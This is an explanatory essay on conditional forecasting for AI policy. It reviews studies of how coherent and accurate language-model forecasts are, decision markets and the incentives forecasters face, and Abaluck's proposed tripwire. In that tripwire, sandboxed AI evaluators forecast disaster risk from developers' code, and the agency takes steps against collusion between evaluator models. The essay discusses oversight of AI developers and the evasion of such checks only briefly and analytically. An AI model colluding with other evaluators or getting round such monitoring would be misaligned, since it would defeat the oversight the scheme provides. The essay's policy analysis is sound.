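The worst model's average gap is about 4.5 times the best model's. Gemini and GLM have the same average gap, but GLM's answers mostly scatter around consistent values, while Gemini's are inconsistent in the same way however Potash words the question. The persistent gap gives extra weight to large errors, so it can exceed the average gap. DeepSeek is almost exactly right on most items and badly off on a few.

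The two most coherent models wrote the fewest reasoning tokens, the units of text a model writes while working out an answer. When a model wrote more of them for one wording of a question than for another, its answers were no more coherent.

All seven models did well when the case stated every probability and the calculation was simple. They did worse when they had to turn words like "usually" into numbers and combine several claims. The average gap on those cases reached 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. Policy forecasts seem closer to the harder cases, since nobody gives a model the probability that Congress will react to a declaration. But the comparison rests on just 90 items per model, and Potash notes that his results by question type are only suggestive.

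### Coffee, headlines and long deadlines

Andrews and Sarkar used GPT-OSS-120B to find out what makes a model less coherent. In one set of trials they added an irrelevant note from the person asking, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way." Most of these notes increased the guaranteed profit, in some cases by an order of magnitude. The biggest increases came from a note expressing optimism about the stock and from one saying the person knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70%.

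An irrelevant number can make a model's forecasts incoherent by pulling every answer in the same direction. Suppose the note about 70% moves each answer a quarter of the way towards 0.7. A model that would have given a declaration a probability of 0.4 and no declaration 0.6 would then give 0.475 and 0.625, which add up to 1.1 rather than 1. This is only an illustration, because the researchers did not test why the notes had an effect, but it suggests that an official who mentions her own guess when asking a model for a forecast might get answers that are less coherent as well as biased.

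Relevant information didn't always help either. Adding a count of how often past returns had fallen in each range made the answers more coherent, but telling the model how to use such counts made them much less so. Adding a news headline about the company also made the answers much less coherent. Policy forecasters would normally want a model to read the news, so this result is worth testing outside the stock market.

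The forecasts were also less coherent when questions involved joint events. Adding 16 questions about how two stocks would move together raised the guaranteed profit by about 0.24 cents, more than the model's average for a single stock. The effect remained when the researchers kept the number of questions the same and changed only how closely the questions were related. A scenario tree consists largely of closely related questions, so its forecasts may be less coherent than a test of separate questions would suggest.

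The researchers also asked about returns two, five and ten years ahead, telling the model to assume the stock would still be listed. The average profit was 0.7 to 0.8 cents, three to four times the average for the next day. These if-then questions all had the same condition, so the researchers couldn't use them to test the product rule.

Asking all 14 questions in a single prompt removed almost all the incoherence, leaving about as much as rounding would produce. An official who wants coherent forecasts from a model can therefore try asking for P(A), both conditional probabilities and P(A and B) together. But the answers may not be more accurate, as Yuan and colleagues found with GPT-5.1. It seems better to ask the questions separately first, because contradictions might reveal a poorly worded question or a forecast the model can't support, and then ask them together.

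### Does coherence predict accuracy?

Paleka and colleagues compared each forecaster's consistency with its Brier score, calculated from questions that had already been settled. Models that broke the product rule less tended to be more accurate. The correlation was 0.92 for questions from platforms and 0.71 for questions from the news. For the total probability rule, the correlations were only 0.20 and −0.11.

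The difference may arise because a model can satisfy the total probability rule by ignoring the condition, while the product rule is harder to satisfy by accident. If a model gives a law a 26% chance overall, 26% after a declaration and 26% without one, the total probability rule holds whatever chance it gives the declaration.

The correlation of 0.92 calls for some caution because it comes from at most 14 combinations of model and prompt, and it was the highest among the ten rules that the researchers tested. It may also partly reflect general ability, since stronger models are better at most things. Scores on a general knowledge exam predicted accuracy too, though less well, with correlations of 0.55 on platform questions and 0.38 on news questions.

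A better test is whether making a model more coherent makes it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a system that asks GPT-4o mini a question and its opposite, finds the coherent pair of answers at which a trader's guaranteed profit is greatest, and reports the answer to the original question. They could then apply this procedure to the system's own answers, up to four times. Another version repeatedly used the total probability rule with new related questions.

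| Version, on news questions | Failed test of opposites | Failed product rule | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini alone | 43% | 88% | 0.185 |
| Four rounds using opposites | 9% | 96% | 0.201 |
| Four rounds using total probability | 53% | 87% | 0.173 |

Enforcing one rule made the model much better at that rule but worse at the product rule, and its forecasts became less accurate. The version that used total probability became more accurate, but the researchers found no reliable improvement across their experiments. The gain may have come from considering related questions rather than from coherence itself. Enforcing all ten rules would have been expensive, at about two cents per question for one round and $2,500 per question for four.

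Andrews and Sarkar found that coherence and accuracy were strongly correlated across their 15 models (rank correlation 0.91). However, the models' Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, and the difference in accuracy was statistically significant for just 32 of the 105 pairs of models, compared with 101 for coherence. Some models' training data may also have included the days they were forecasting, which could make them look more accurate than they are.

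Potash looked for the same relationship within each model. On questions where a model's direct answer and its implied answer were far apart, its direct answer was 2.2 to 4.8 times as far from the truth as on questions where they nearly agreed. Part of this is automatic, as he points out, because if a model gives a law a 26% chance directly and its other answers imply 40%, at least one of the two must be off by seven points or more.

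The gap between a model's direct and implied answers is therefore a useful warning, but it doesn't show which answer to trust. When the two conflicted, the implied answer was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini but only 28% for Haiku. Across all questions, each model's implied answer was better than its direct answer less than half the time. An official could use conflicts to decide which forecasts need a human expert, but she shouldn't assume that breaking a question into scenarios will correct a model's direct answer.

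### Probabilities inside the model

The numbers a model states might differ from what it represents internally. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (September 2026) tried to measure these internal representations in 12 open-weight models. They recorded each model's internal activity as it read statements such as "The city of Surat is located in India", then trained a probe, a classifier that estimates from that activity how likely the model was to treat the statement as true, false or neither. The "neither" examples were about invented cities, drugs and words. They trained another probe on sentences of the form "Given x, P".

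The researchers then tested whether the probabilities for P, for x and for "Given x, P" could come from a single joint distribution. At most 0.21% of the pairs fitted exactly, but most were close. For the typical model, the probabilities had to change by an average of 1.5 percentage points to fit when the statements were about cities, 5.2 for drugs and 6.2 for words. Dies and colleagues describe the probabilities as approximately coherent.

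It is hard to tell how much of this would carry over to forecasts. The probe measures how far the model treats "Given x, P" as true. Under the truth conditions the researchers use, as under de Finetti's, that sentence is neither true nor false when x is false. In the running example, the measure would therefore be the joint probability, 0.2, instead of the conditional probability, 0.5. The researchers say their estimate isn't the usual conditional probability. Some of the incoherence may also come from the probes, which learned from the researchers' labels.

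The models also gave "x and P" a different probability from "P and x". This is incoherent because both describe the same event. A survey of models should therefore ask for the joint probability of a declaration and a law in both orders.

The study mainly aimed to measure how stable a model's beliefs are, meaning how often a belief survives when the model considers it alongside other things it doesn't reject. Among statements the models treated as equally likely to be true, the less stable ones usually shifted more when a user disagreed. This happened in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, but the effect was clearly distinguishable from zero in only 11. If the same held for forecasts, two models that both gave a law a 70% chance could differ greatly in how easily an argument would change that number.

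### Models, people and policy questions

People's forecasts can be very incoherent on the measure that Andrews and Sarkar use. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment on future events, people's average estimates for the two parts of an event added up to far more than their estimate for the whole. A bookmaker could make about 13 cents per dollar from those averages, much more than from GPT-OSS-120B but less than from Mistral Small 3.2. The comparison is rough, since the people judged Mars landings and mergers of space agencies, while the models had 60 days of data on each stock.

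People's errors are also more consistent in direction than models'. People usually overestimate the probability of joint events. In Potash's questions, Haiku and DeepSeek tended to do the same, but Gemini showed the opposite tendency. A correction based on human psychology, such as giving the joint estimate less weight, might therefore make some models' forecasts worse.

None of these four papers tests whether a model's forecasts of a threshold event and a policy response are consistent with each other. Paleka and colleagues come nearest, with an example that asks whether the US will pass a federal law on the ethical use of AI in energy management before 2028, whether Canada will adopt a national AI policy by then, and whether both will happen. But both events are policy responses and neither is a condition for the other, so the example can only test whether the joint probability stays within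 the limits set by the two separate probabilities. They also released 3,000 sets of linked questions on many subjects, due to be settled by 2028, which anyone can use to check a new model today.

A direct test would be cheap. Asking five questions about each of 100 pairs of threshold events and policy responses, with each question worded three ways, would take 1,500 prompts. Potash's 1,590 prompts cost about $1 to $70 per model.

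The main difficulty would be controlling what information a model uses. In all four studies, models worked from the question, data in the prompt or what they had learned in training, but a useful policy forecast requires current news. If a model searches the web in each session, it may find a report on a stalled bill when asked about a law and miss it when asked about a law after a declaration. Its answers could then conflict because they rest on different information, as an expert's answers from two different months might. Researchers could separate this effect from incoherent reasoning by running the test once with free searching and once with the same articles in every session.

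## Can policy be based on if-then forecasts?

An official with coherent and accurate forecasts could still use them to choose the wrong policy. P(B given A) is the probability of a law in futures with a declaration, which doesn't tell the official whether the declaration would cause the law. An agency that will need a licensing office if the law passes can rely on this probability, because the agency only has to predict. A company deciding whether to make the declaration, or a Congress deciding whether to pass the law, has to know what its own act would change.

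### When the safer policy looks more dangerous

Suppose the condition is now the law and the outcome is a serious AI accident in 2030. The expert keeps her beliefs about the declaration and the law over the same 1,000 futures and adds her beliefs about accidents.

| | Futures | Futures with an accident | Chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration and law | 200 | 30 | 15% |
| Declaration, no law | 200 | 40 | 20% |
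| No declaration, law | 60 | 2 | 3% |
| No declaration, no law | 540 | 27 | 5% |

She thinks the law makes an accident less likely with or without a declaration. But if a survey asks her how likely an accident is if the law passes and if it doesn't, she will correctly answer 12% (32 of 260 futures) and 9% (67 of 740). An official who took the difference for the law's effect would conclude that licensing makes an accident more likely.

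The figures are misleading because Congress legislates mostly when it is frightened. A declaration occurs in 77% of the futures with a law and only 27% of those without one. To find the law's effect, we have to hold the danger constant by assuming a declaration in 40% of futures whether or not the law passes. The chance of an accident is then 8% with the law (0.4 × 15% + 0.6 × 3.3%) and 11% without it (0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 5%).

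Statisticians write these last two figures as P(accident given do(law)) and P(accident given do(no law)), where "do" means that someone brings the condition about. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, a 2025 essay on using betting markets to make decisions, the blogger Dynomight gives a medical comparison. People with high vitamin D are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low vitamin D, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. Randomised trials suggest that taking vitamin D helps only a little, if at all.

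No coherence check would detect the problem. The expert's two conditional forecasts imply a 9.9% overall chance of an accident, which matches her table, and a bookmaker could not guarantee a profit by betting against her. A proper scoring rule would also reward her for answering 12% and 9%, because those are the right answers to the survey question.

A survey designer can reduce the problem by stating in the question how dangerous the situation is. If the survey tells the forecaster that a developer has made a declaration, then asks for the chance of an accident with and without the law, she will answer 15% with it and 20% without it. This removes the problem entirely here only because the declaration is the one thing that affects both Congress's decision and the risk. Real legislators also respond to classified briefings, near misses and rumours, and no questionnaire can list them all.

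### Letting prices choose the policy

Hanson wanted to use conditional forecasts to choose policies directly. In his short manifesto, *Futarchy*, elected representatives define a measure of national welfare and speculators bet on which policies would raise it. This kind of market, called a decision market, takes bets on each option and calls them off if that option isn't chosen. His slides for a 2002 talk, *Conditional Markets*, use the example of moving troops. One market prices the chance of war if the US moves them, another prices it if the US doesn't, and the government compares the two.

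The simplest rule is to choose the option with the best forecast. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) credits Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm with the first formal treatment of a decision-maker who acts on experts' forecasts, and Yiling Chen and Ian Kash with extending it. One difficulty is that the forecaster's score depends on which option is chosen, so she may want the wrong one to be chosen.

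Suppose an agency wants to halve serious security breaches at AI companies. It can choose licensing or voluntary pledges, and it scores its adviser's forecast only for the option it adopts. The adviser believes licensing has a 60% chance of success and pledges have a 10% chance. If she says so, the agency chooses licensing, and she expects a Brier penalty of 0.24. If she instead says 5% for licensing and 10% for pledges, the agency chooses pledges, and she expects a penalty of 0.09, because she can easily predict that pledges will fail.

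*Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) describes a remedy found by Chen, Kash and colleagues. The agency gives every option some chance of adoption and divides each score by that chance. If the option with the best forecast gets a 90% chance and the other gets 10%, scores on the less likely option are multiplied by ten.

| Adviser's forecasts | Expected penalty if the best forecast always wins | Expected penalty with the lottery |
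|---|---|---|
| Honest: licensing 60%, pledges 10% | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| False: licensing 5%, pledges 10% | 0.09 | 0.63 |

The division cancels the chances of adoption, so her expected total is the same as if the agency were certain to try both options and score her on both. Lying about licensing would now lower that total.

A lottery would also solve the problem of cause and effect. If a random draw decided whether the US had a licensing law, frightening futures would be no more common with the law than without it, and the expert's honest conditional forecasts would be 8% and 11%.

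The drawback is that the agency sometimes adopts the policy it expects to fail, which in the example lowers its chance of halving breaches from 60% to 55%. The political damage is probably greater, since after a serious breach a minister would have to explain that officials had preferred licensing but the draw had picked pledges. Hanson, in *Decision Selection Bias*, suggests a milder version, in which a government randomly rejects about 5% of the changes it would otherwise have adopted. That never imposes a bad new policy, but he accepts that forecasts for the adopted changes could still be biased. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes scoring experts on observable stand-ins for the consequences, so that their scores no longer depend on the decision and the agency can always take the best option.

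Boutilier studied experts who care about the decision itself. In his example, a mayor will move a ceremony from the park to a banquet hall if rain is likely, and the weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner. Without a correction, the forecaster will exaggerate the chance of rain. Boutilier proposes a payment that offsets the expert's interest, so that the two together act like a proper score. If licensing would reduce the value of an AI company employee's shares by $50,000, the government would have to pay her $50,000 more whenever it chose licensing. It would also need to know what the shares were worth to her, although Boutilier shows that even a rough estimate limits how much she can gain by misreporting.

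### The 2025 dispute

Dynomight's essay denied that letting a market make a decision makes its prices measure causal effects. Suppose coin A lands heads 60% of the time, while coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Traders bet on heads for each coin. The coin with the higher price gets flipped, and traders in the other coin get refunds.

Coin A is slightly better, but traders will pay more for coin B if they expect to learn before the market closes whether it always lands heads or always lands tails. If it always lands heads, its price will rise, the market will flip it, and they will win. If it always lands tails, its price will collapse and they will get their money back. Someone who pays 90 cents can therefore gain 10 cents and can hardly lose. Bolton Bailey, a Manifold user, ran this market, and coin B soon reached 90%, according to *Manifold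 becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*.

Dynomight also proved that no payout formula solves the problem if the market refunds bets whenever the price is too low. Two traders might agree about how well licensing would work in futures where the market chooses it, but disagree about the other futures. Both get refunds in those other futures, so they will bid the same amount, and the price can't reflect their disagreement.

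Hanson had already listed this problem, as "decision selection bias", among the potential problems in his 2002 slides. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, he agrees that the coin prices are badly biased, but says this happens only when new information appears after traders set prices and before somebody decides. His remedies are to let people with inside information trade, to announce the moment of decision just beforehand, and to decide immediately from the prices. If nobody knows when the decision will come, he says "wait" should be an option at every step.

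In Bailey's market, the closing price was right because traders had learned what coin B was. Dynomight proposed a harder version in which, each day, there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes at once and a 1 in 30 chance that the organiser reveals what coin B is. Traders should then value coin B at about 74 cents before anything happens. If coin B had only a 50% chance of always landing heads, they would still value it at about 67 cents, so a sudden closing would make the market flip a coin that is ten points worse than coin A. Hanson replies that a "wait" option would remove this bias.

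Both of them seem to be right, and the importance of the problem for AI policy depends on how often the bad sequence occurs. A company's board can announce that it will decide on Friday at noon from that morning's prices. Congress can't easily do the same, because it debates a bill for months while developers publish test results and intelligence agencies give private briefings, and it votes on information that most traders never had. Hanson's remedies would require informed officials to trade on a pending bill, which most legislatures would regard as corruption. Dynomight suggests treating conditional markets like observational statistics, as one piece of evidence among others, and that is the more realistic use for a market on AI legislation.

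### Abaluck's tripwire

Abaluck would use forecasts more narrowly, to decide when a regulator should step in. Karnofsky's commitments take effect once a model has shown a dangerous capability. Abaluck objects that measured capabilities may be poor guides to danger, or may appear only after a dangerous change that nobody measured.

1. A government agency, or an outside body working for it, runs several forecasting models built on leading AI systems. These evaluators can read, but not alter, each leading developer's code, training runs and research notes.
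2. Each evaluator separately forecasts specific disasters 1, 3, 6 and 12 months ahead, assuming that current and planned research continues.
3. If the forecasts pass a set level, the agency pauses the developer's work on frontier models, and people audit it.
4. Work resumes when the forecast risk of resuming has fallen and stayed lower for a fixed period.

To protect trade secrets, the evaluators would run on machines disconnected from the internet and release only probabilities and sealed explanations. To discourage collusion, the agency would use models from several sources without telling developers which ones. Companies that deliberately hid information would face penalties, up to losing permission to train models.

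Abaluck finds that the best current models forecast about as well as the median member of the public and worse than proven superforecasters. He would use superforecasters' predictions alongside the models' until the models catch up. He also sets out three tests. Evaluators with inside information should beat public forecasts of ordinary events, such as release dates and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. They should correctly forecast events related to catastrophe, such as how much a model can speed up the training of other models, or biosecurity failures short of disaster. And they should beat superforecasters or prediction markets on all of these.

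The trigger level is harder to set. Abaluck says that a risk of extinction above 10% within a year would require immediate action, but he leaves the exact threshold for separate analysis. He suggests the agency might combine several risks by taking the largest. With a 10% trigger, that rule would not lead to action on three independent disasters at 8% each, although the chance of at least one is 22%.

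The chance of disaster given that research continues can also differ from the chance if the developer continued whatever its tests showed. Suppose that in 10 of 100 futures, next month's tests reveal a danger, and the developer stops in 8 of them. If it continues despite the danger, the chance of disaster is 30%. In the other 90 futures, it continues and the chance is 1%. The chance of disaster given that research continues is then 1.6%, but if the developer continued whatever the tests showed, it would be 3.9%. The lower figure depends on the developer's caution in response to the tests, so it would be a mistake to cite it as a reason for skipping them.

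Abaluck admits that counterfactual forecasts, which estimate how the risk would change under different regulations, would in principle be more useful for decisions. He prefers conditional forecasts because counterfactual ones depend heavily on the details of each regulation. He argues that a conditional forecast can show that some action is needed without showing which. That seems a fair defence of an alarm, but setting off the alarm would impose a pause, which is itself a particular regulation. If rivals abroad or outside the scheme took the lead during the pause, the total risk might not fall.

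### A forecast that changes its own subject

Suppose that the chance of a disaster is 12% if research continues and 2% if an agency pauses it, and that the agency pauses research whenever the forecast exceeds 10%. If an evaluator gives a single forecast of the chance of a disaster, it can't be right. Any forecast above 10% causes a pause, which makes the chance 2%, while any other forecast lets research continue, which makes the chance 12%.

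A gradual response would avoid the contradiction. If the chance of a pause rose steadily from 0% at a forecast of 0% to 100% at a forecast of 20%, a forecast of 8% would be correct, because it would bring a 40% chance of a pause and so an 8% chance of disaster (12% − 0.4 × 10%). But an agency that saw only the 8% might think the developer's work was safer than it is. Abaluck's version assumes that research continues, so it stays at 12% whatever the agency does, and the agency knows that 12% is the risk without a pause.

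Similarly, one reader of an essay on AI risk argued that if governments would certainly divert an approaching asteroid, the chance that it destroys civilisation is about zero, but that is no reason to cancel the diversion. The reader doubted that AI risk has a clear "no mitigation" case to forecast, because companies make their systems more reliable as part of ordinary product work. Abaluck's biological example avoids some of this difficulty by naming the safeguards that the developer leaves out.

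But if forecasts assume that research continues, the agency can't score the ones above the trigger. Each of them leads to a pause, so the condition is never met. Over time, the agency could learn whether its 3% forecasts were right, but never whether its 12% forecasts were. The lottery used in decision markets would fix this only if the agency sometimes let a developer continue after a forecast passed the trigger. No government could defend that for a disaster that might kill a million people. The agency could use a lottery to test milder triggers, such as one that starts an extra audit when security breaches become likely.

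Forecasts of policy responses can also change the outcomes they predict. If a respected panel announces a 50% chance of a licensing law after a declaration, companies that believe the forecast may begin lobbying against the law before anyone makes a declaration, which might make the law less likely than the panel predicted.

### Should governments use these numbers at all?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. She can point to similar past cases, as car insurers do, rely on a well-understood theory, as astronomers do with asteroids, or ask people to trust her judgement. They think human extinction by AI has no similar cases and no adequate theory, so forecasts of it are guesses, and a government that restricts people's freedom because of a guess can't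 give them a reason they should accept.

They think a good record elsewhere doesn't help much. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability, and another who is just as good but never gives a probability below 1%. They calculate that an observer would need about a hundred million forecasts under the log score, and a trillion under the Brier score, to be 95% sure that the better forecaster scores higher. But they assume that the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answer the same ones, so that luck affects them alike, about 100,000 are enough under the log score, and about 1,000 if every event has a true chance below 1%. The objection about similar cases remains, because skill at forecasting a thousand rare storms and bank failures may not carry over to AI.

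These arguments apply more strongly to forecasts of AI disasters than to forecasts of the policy response. Abaluck's tripwire depends on estimating the probability of unprecedented disasters, the kind of estimate Narayanan and Kapoor distrust, and his validation tests cover only more frequent events. Whether Congress will pass a law after a shock is a more ordinary political forecast. Forecasters can compare it with what followed past nuclear accidents, financial crises and terrorist attacks, even if they disagree about which comparison is best. Narayanan and Kapoor also support forecasting AI milestones and economic effects, provided the questions are clear.

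One reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that their doubts about estimating risk also apply to their own claims. They argue that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and a reader asked how they could know that if nobody can estimate the risk. Defenders of forecasting can also say that a decision may imply a probability even when nobody states one. If a law would cost $10 billion and would certainly prevent an accident costing $200 billion, a government that weighs only those costs and rejects the law is acting as though the accident has less than a 5% chance. Stating the number at least lets other people challenge it. Narayanan and Kapoor would still let people publish forecasts, but they want each one to come with its method and evidence.

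In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) objects to relying on probability alone. He gives the example of a six-sided die with only three sides seen, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star might reasonably be put at 1/3, the share among the sides seen. But the three unseen sides could all be blank or all have stars, so the chance could be as low as 1/6 or as high as 4/6. Lohn calls the lower number Belief and the higher one Plausibility, and the gap between them measures ignorance.

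In the running example, an expert who has studied Congress for years might have 45% certainty that a law would follow a declaration, 45% certainty that it wouldn't, and 10% ignorance. A newcomer might have 5%, 5% and 90%. Lohn's formula divides the certainty in favour by the total certainty, so both would give a probability of 0.5, even though the expert has much stronger evidence. Lohn would therefore have officials also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Officials couldn't check these answers by seeing whether they add up to 100%, as they would with probabilities, because the newcomer's answers add up to only 10% without contradiction.

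Lohn acknowledges that Belief and Plausibility are also attempts to quantify the unknowable, and that analysts have had less practice with them. Methods for combining experts' estimates can also give very different results. In his example, two experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If they are ignorant about the rest, their combined Belief is 32% and their Plausibility is 100%. If they instead assign the rest to no catastrophe, one method gives 4% for both measures, and another gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. An official could therefore change the result greatly by choosing how to treat the remaining probability.

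Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates. An official can test whether a policy does this by working out which probability would change her decision. Suppose preparing a licensing office straight after a declaration costs $10 million, and saves $40 million if the law passes. Preparing is worthwhile if the chance of a law is above 25%. Of the three coherent forecasters who gave 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, only the last would advise against it. The official can therefore stop asking for more precise numbers and ask that forecaster why Congress probably wouldn't pass the law.
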